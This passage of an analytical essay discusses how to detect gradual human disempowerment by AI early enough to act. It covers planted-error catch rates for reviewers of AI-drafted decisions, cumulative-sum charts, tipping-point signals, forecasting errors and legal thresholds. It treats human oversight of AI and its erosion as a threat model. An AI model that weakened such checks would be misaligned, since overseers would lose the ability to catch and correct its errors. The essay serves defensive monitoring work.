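Averaging is also the wrong way to combine rates when each step depends on the one before. To correct a bad AI decision, a reviewer has to notice it, object to it, and get it changed. If reviewers notice 80% of bad decisions, object to half of those, and succeed in 10% of their objections, they correct 4% of bad decisions, but the average of the three rates is 47%. Training that helped reviewers notice every bad decision would raise the average to 53% but the share they correct only to 5%. An index of influence should multiply rates like these or report the lowest one.

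A dashboard can avoid the problem of weights by showing each indicator separately. The website *Tracking AI Influence* does this, but it presents AI's growing influence as a possible sign of gradual disempowerment, so the objection to adoption figures applies to it too. The site would be more informative if it paired each figure on AI use with one on what people can still change. For benefits decisions, it could show what share AI drafts, what share of planted errors officials catch, and what share of justified objections succeed. If AI's share rose from 30% to 80% and the other two figures held steady, officials would have delegated more without obviously losing influence. If they began catching half as many errors, the same rise would be much more worrying.

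## Whether slow change can be seen early enough to act

A valid measure is useless as a warning if it comes too late. People need time to publish the figures, confirm that the change is real, decide what to do, and rebuild the human capacity they have lost. A warning helps only if these steps together take less time than remains before reversal becomes impractical:

publishing + confirming + deciding + restoring < time left

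### An agency with six years

Suppose a benefits agency starts handing its decisions to AI. It has 40 experienced caseworkers who could train replacements, loses five of them a year, and needs at least ten to run a training programme. It can therefore return to human decision-making for about six years, or 72 months. The table compares two ways of watching for lost skill, and all its durations are assumptions.

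| Step | Yearly survey, no plan | Quarterly survey, response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and publish the first sign | 12 months | 4 months |
| Confirm it | 12 months | 6 months |
| Decide what to do | 24 months | 3 months |
| Recruit and train staff | 36 months | 36 months |
| Total | 84 months | 49 months |

The agency finishes a year too late with the yearly survey, but 23 months early with the quarterly survey and a response agreed in advance. Better data alone would cut the total time only to 70 months, so most of the improvement comes from the advance agreement. The agency could save more time by starting to recruit at the first sign, but it might train people it turns out not to need.

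Some of these durations are much easier to find out than others. The publication date is scheduled, and a statistician can calculate how long confirmation should take. Tests without AI give some idea of how long restoring capacity would take. The time left is the least certain, especially for a whole society, because nobody has observed a society pass the point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a loss as permanent only once people can't realistically reverse it, so the agency can estimate its deadline by tracking the means of reversal, such as the number of people who could still train others.

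For whole societies, the available figures come from speculative models. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that rely on AI able to outperform people at most work. The simulated institutions lose the ability to reverse course after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. These durations follow from the model's assumptions, so they can illustrate the condition but can't be used to estimate how long a government has.

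### How often to measure, and how many cases

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Going from 1% to 26% in that time means doubling about every 1.3 months. The share can't keep doubling, because two more doublings would take it past 100%, but the ratio of AI-led work to other work could keep growing as fast as it did in those six months. The share would then be about 1% in February, 6% in May, 26% in August, 67% in November and 92% the next February. A survey taken every February would show a jump from 1% to 92%.

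Rare events pose the opposite problem, because even frequent measurements say little unless each covers a huge number of cases. The number needed in each of two periods is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

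| Starting rate | Change to detect | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076% (severe reality distortion potential in Claude chats) | Rise of a fifth | About 570,000 |
| 0.076% | Doubling | About 31,000 |
| 26% | Rise of a fifth | About 1,200 |

Anthropic can easily rate 570,000 conversations. A smaller company that rated 10,000 a month would need nearly five years to rate that many for each period it compared. A large enough sample protects against chance variation but not against a change in how the model rates conversations.

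Small surveys can miss slow change even in common answers. *I started with a workplace question* describes a survey of 299 employees at British organisations that had introduced AI. Daily users were the most likely to report deferring to AI and finding it hard to work without it. The post suggests this may be an early sign of gradual disempowerment, but notes that the answers are self-reported and come from a single point in time. Repeating the survey would help, but with 299 people each time, it could reliably detect only changes of about 11 percentage points or more.

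### Adding up small shortfalls

A slow decline is easy to miss because each new figure looks like ordinary variation. A *cumulative-sum chart* adds the small shortfalls together.

Suppose an office plants 100 errors a month in AI-drafted decisions, and its reviewers usually catch 80%. By chance alone, the monthly figure typically varies by about four points in either direction. The office wants to know if the true rate falls to 76%, so it takes the midpoint, 78%, as its reference. Each month it adds the amount by which the catch rate is below 78, or subtracts the amount by which it is above. If the total would go below zero, the office resets it to zero:

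new total = max(0, old total + 78 − this month's catch rate)

Suppose the monthly rates are 77, 75, 79, 74, 76, 73 and 75. Subtracting each rate from 78 and adding up the results gives a running total of 1, 4, 3, 7, 9, 14 and 17. An office that had set its threshold for action at 16 would act in the seventh month, although no single month's rate was alarming.

A lower alarm level gives earlier warnings but more false ones. These averages assume that each month's variation is independent of the last.

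| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Delay after the true rate falls to 76% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | About 3 years | About 4 months |
| 12 points | About 10 years | About 6 months |
| 16 points | About 28 years | About 8 months |
| 20 points | About 78 years | About 10 months |

If each office produces one false alarm every 28 years, a ministry watching 100 such offices would get one about every three and a half months. It would need either a higher alarm level, which would detect real changes later, or an easy way to check each alarm.

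The office also has to keep normal fixed at 80%. If it reset normal each year to the previous year's average, a fall of one point a year would never put the catch rate much more than a point below normal. The rate could drop a long way before the chart raised an alarm. People make the same mistake when they get used to each year's level.

### Signs that a system is about to tip

Some systems change abruptly once they pass a threshold. Researchers who study such systems, mainly in ecology, look for two warning signs: *critical slowing down*, in which the system takes longer to recover from small shocks, and rising variance. A ball in a bowl shows why they go together. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly after each knock, so it also wanders further from the centre.

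In a simple model, a fraction *a* of each month's deviation from normal remains the next month, and each month adds a random shock with variance s². The long-run variance of the deviations is then s²/(1 − a²). Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the time it takes half of a shock to fade from one month to almost seven, and roughly doubles the typical size of the deviations.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose watching for these signs in measures of human skill. In their model, people's ability H changes according to:

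dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the model, people delegate a share D of their work to AI. They learn at rate α from the work they keep and forget at rate β as they hand work over. A small constant, ε, is included so that they can relearn a skill from nothing. Delegation grows when AI's ability, K, exceeds people's, and when others are delegating too. In simulations, people's average ability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, but falls to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90.

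Park and colleagues call the threshold at about 0.85 a hypothesis, because existing evidence supports the rates of forgetting but not a sudden collapse. Their attempt to place real AI systems on the scale shows that it would be hard to use. They divide AI scores on four benchmarks by human experts' scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. A less generous reading of its bar exam result lowers that to 0.83, below the threshold. All the later models they list are at 0.94 or above. If the threshold is right, AI has already crossed it, and a warning would come too late to prevent that.

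The model also gives a reason to doubt the warning signs. Without random shocks, its tipping point is at K = 1. With them, collapse comes earlier, near K = 0.85, because a large shock can cause it while people are still recovering fairly quickly from smaller ones. Recovery may therefore slow very little before the collapse.

Park and colleagues' claim that recovery could take centuries is weaker still. It depends on a learning rate fitted to 15 countries' school mathematics scores. With that rate, the equation implies that people who had lost all ability would need about 350 years to regain half of it even if AI vanished, which is far longer than schools and training courses take to teach people.

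Both warning signs may be absent if people lose skill steadily, with no threshold. An office's catch rate could fall from 80% to 60% over ten years with much the same monthly variation and the same recovery after each shock. A cumulative-sum chart would detect that fall. Variance can also rise when skill hasn't changed. If the office saved money by planting 25 errors a month instead of 100, the typical variation in its catch rate would double. Reliably detecting that variance has doubled also takes almost six years of monthly readings before the change and as many after it.

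*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that long-running studies and time-series methods might detect disempowerment in the armed forces before its worst effects occur. It also warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they have given up authority. To detect such losses early, a fixed baseline and a simple chart are a better start than tipping-point signals.

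### What past forecasts say about the time left

The agency's deadline was based on losing five trainers a year. If better AI led it to cut ten a year, it would have three years instead of six, and even the faster plan would take too long. An estimate of the time left therefore depends partly on forecasts of AI progress, which have mostly predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On average, subject experts had given a 24.6% probability to the progress AI later made on four tests. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, had given it 9.7%. Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than extending the current trend.

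*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes similar errors since then. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

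Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, were 20 points too low.

Forecasters also did better on AI's effects than on its abilities. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. They were right that it would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Institutions evidently take time to hand over work that AI can already do, which leaves more time to act. But Anthropic's research index suggests that an organisation keen to use AI can hand over much of this work within months. A planner should update the deadline every year and check whether the plan would still work if the time left were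 half the best estimate.

### Who would notice, and who could respond

Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND thinks tracking can give warning because the danger comes from the trend rather than any single decision to delegate. He and his colleagues are developing *agency audits*, which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as companies now test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks. The method is promising, but the audits have not yet produced results that could show whether a warning would come in time.

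*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that people would notice slow change and resist it. It objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out society's response. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers that AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were.

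Politicians have noticed AI's effect on jobs. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that American employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly would tax technology companies to pay for training and support for workers. In the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the technologist Jason Goldman, who supports the bill, recalls that internet policy came years after the consequences did.

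Job losses are unusually visible, though. A worker who loses a job to AI knows it, whereas people don't protest when a reviewer approves work without reading it. Ordinary politics is therefore a reasonable safeguard against mass unemployment but a poor one against rubber-stamping. But protest also follows blame, as *Why do we need social singularity?* observes, so people may react strongly to layoffs that AI didn't cause. The essay also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

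Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that institutions will respond. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that many are already too weak to correct their mistakes. Its best example is American schools, where the education researcher Thomas Kane says pupils' progress began to decline after policymakers "switched off the early warning system" of holding schools to account for test results. The timing doesn't prove that the policy change caused the decline, but the case shows that a government can dismantle a warning system while the problem it was meant to detect is getting worse.

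Sahoo objects that the people who must respond will by then depend on AI themselves. Safeguards such as audits and appeals need expert staff, and delegating work to AI erodes their expertise. The problem is most serious for an agency that uses AI to analyse its data, draft its options and train its staff, and less serious if some officials can still check the figures unaided. Sahoo proposes protecting the budgets of bodies that work on long-term problems, and reserving some decisions for human deliberation even though this is inefficient.

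An easier precaution would be for officials who monitor an indicator to record what they think the data show before they see the AI's analysis. Boudreaux does something similar, writing down ideas before asking an AI for fear of accepting whatever it offers. If the officials' conclusions nearly always changed to match the AI's, that would be worth investigating.

### Agreeing on thresholds in advance

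Agreeing on a threshold in advance speeds up the decision and makes each small step harder to excuse. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. If it became law, Congress wouldn't have to debate the extension during the crisis. But unemployment is a late sign of lost bargaining power, and it doesn't measure whether officials still control the decisions they sign.

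Thresholds for human influence would have to use less settled measures, so the first response should require little effort. The office that plants errors could set its first alarm at 8 points, which gives a warning after about four months but a false one every three years. The alarm would trigger a special check with about 650 planted errors, enough to be reasonably sure of telling a catch rate of 76% from one of 80%. The office would have to limit the share of decisions that AI drafts only if the check confirmed the fall. A false alarm would then take some staff time instead of disrupting the whole service.

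Somebody also has to enforce the limit. A legislature can tie money to a threshold, as Wyden's bill would. A ministry can write one into its contract with an AI supplier and have an outside auditor do the measuring. A threshold that a company sets for itself is the weakest arrangement, because the managers who would have to stop the work would also lose by stopping it. Even a law can fail, since legislators can repeal it when it starts to hurt. Repeal would be harder if it required a public vote and a published reason.

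Some protective rules don't need a threshold. Park and colleagues simulated a requirement that people do a fifth of tasks without AI, and report that it preserves 92% more ability. That gain raises ability only from 0.16 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is full ability. Keeping it above 0.5 took two days in five without AI. These numbers are no more reliable than the rest of the model, but a practice rule helps when the deadline for acting is unknown, because it starts protecting skills immediately, whether or not anyone detects a decline.

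### What the law requires so far

Official monitoring has begun with employment. Giella reports that three American states require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. In June 2026 both houses of New York's legislature passed a bill that would go further, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. In August the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

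Monroe's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) describes what existing federal data can show about AI at work. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, want more and better data. Experts told Roll Call that the biggest change may be in the tasks people do rather than in mass unemployment.

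If they are right, layoff notices will miss most of it. The notices also leave out jobs that employers never fill, which account for most of the gap that the payroll studies found among young workers. New York's reports would be more useful because they cover hiring, but a firm that automated a department in January might not report it until the following year. Employers also have reasons to distort their answers, because blaming AI for a layoff instead of weak sales may reassure investors but upset employees.

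For public decisions, the nearest official equivalent is the registers of government AI systems, which list the systems agencies use but not whether officials still catch the systems' errors. A legislature that wanted warning of lost influence could start by requiring each agency it funds that uses AI for high-stakes decisions to plant errors every month, publish the catch rate within weeks, and keep the same baseline from year to year.
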